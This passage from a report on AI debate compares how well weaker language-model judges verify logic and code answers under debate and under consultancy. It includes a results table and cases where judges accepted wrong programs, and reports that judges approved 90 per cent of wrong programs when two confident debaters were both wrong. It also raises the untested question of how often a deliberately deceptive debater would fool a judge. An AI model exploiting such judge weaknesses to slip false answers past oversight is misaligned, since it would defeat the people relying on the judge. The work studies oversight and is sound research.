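$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so it penalises judges who approve everything. If 74 per cent of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 74 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 43 per cent.

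*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports judges' scores and how often judges did some checking of their own when they reached a correct verdict.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
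| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped clearly in the first three pairings, mostly because the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair was about half as large with a simpler prompt. In the last two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without testing it.

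One successful objection concerned a problem about building a tree (a branching diagram) in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number. The proposer's program accepted some impossible totals. For a tree with three points, the smallest possible total is five, but the program would accept three. The critic pointed this out, and the judge worked through the example and rejected the program. Without the critic, the same judge had approved it after trying only the supplied examples and one trivial case.

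In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the proposer's program gave the right result for every input except zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and accepted the solution with high confidence.

A case like this involves no label error or lie. The proposer chose its own answer and may not have known it was wrong. The code and logic studies can therefore show that judges accept false claims on well-defined questions, but not how often a debater who is trying to deceive would succeed. Judges in these studies can also see the whole problem and the proposed solution, whereas a QuALITY judge sees only the lines of the story that the debaters provide.

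### When both debaters are wrong

Elasky and Nakasako also ran debates in which two copies of a model each wrote a program and defended it. The judge could approve both programs, one or neither. On the repaired programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and the weaker GPT-5-nano as the judge, both programs were correct in 82 per cent of rounds. In the rounds where both were wrong, the judge correctly rejected both 11 per cent of the time under debate and 62 per cent of the time under consultancy, where each model defends its program without answering the other.

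The judge approved wrong programs 30 per cent of the time when it saw only the code, 39 per cent after consultancy and 90 per cent after debate. The researchers attribute this to the judge seeing two confident opponents answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21 per cent of all verdicts relative to code alone, and about three quarters of those changes were for the worse.

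Faulty tests seem unlikely to explain the 50-point gap, because the researchers compared the two methods on the same tasks and the tests had recently been repaired. Any faulty tests that remained would tend to show up in rounds in which both programs failed, since a bad test can fail two correct programs. But to produce a gap that large, about half of those rounds would have to involve correct programs and bad tests.

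The 11 per cent figure comes from one pair of models on one dataset. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the study's 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one, so the direction of the result is typical, but 11 per cent is extreme. The later study got better results with a critic who did not have to defend a rival answer, which suggests that the format matters too.

A reading question with no correct option also gives the judge two wrong answers. A code judge can correctly reject both programs, but a QuALITY judge has to divide 100 per cent between the two options, so doubt about one becomes support for the other, as it did in "Rx". The scepticism that helped the judge in the code consultancies would not help here, because the judge has no way to record it.

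Letting QuALITY judges answer "neither" would solve this in principle, but the code results suggest that some judges would rarely use the option after hearing two confident arguments. Letting debaters write their own answers, as Michael and colleagues propose, would not be enough either, because the models in the code debates did this and were sometimes both wrong. Letting a debater attack one answer without defending another might help more. The debater who rejected both options in "Rx" could then have done so without defending either.
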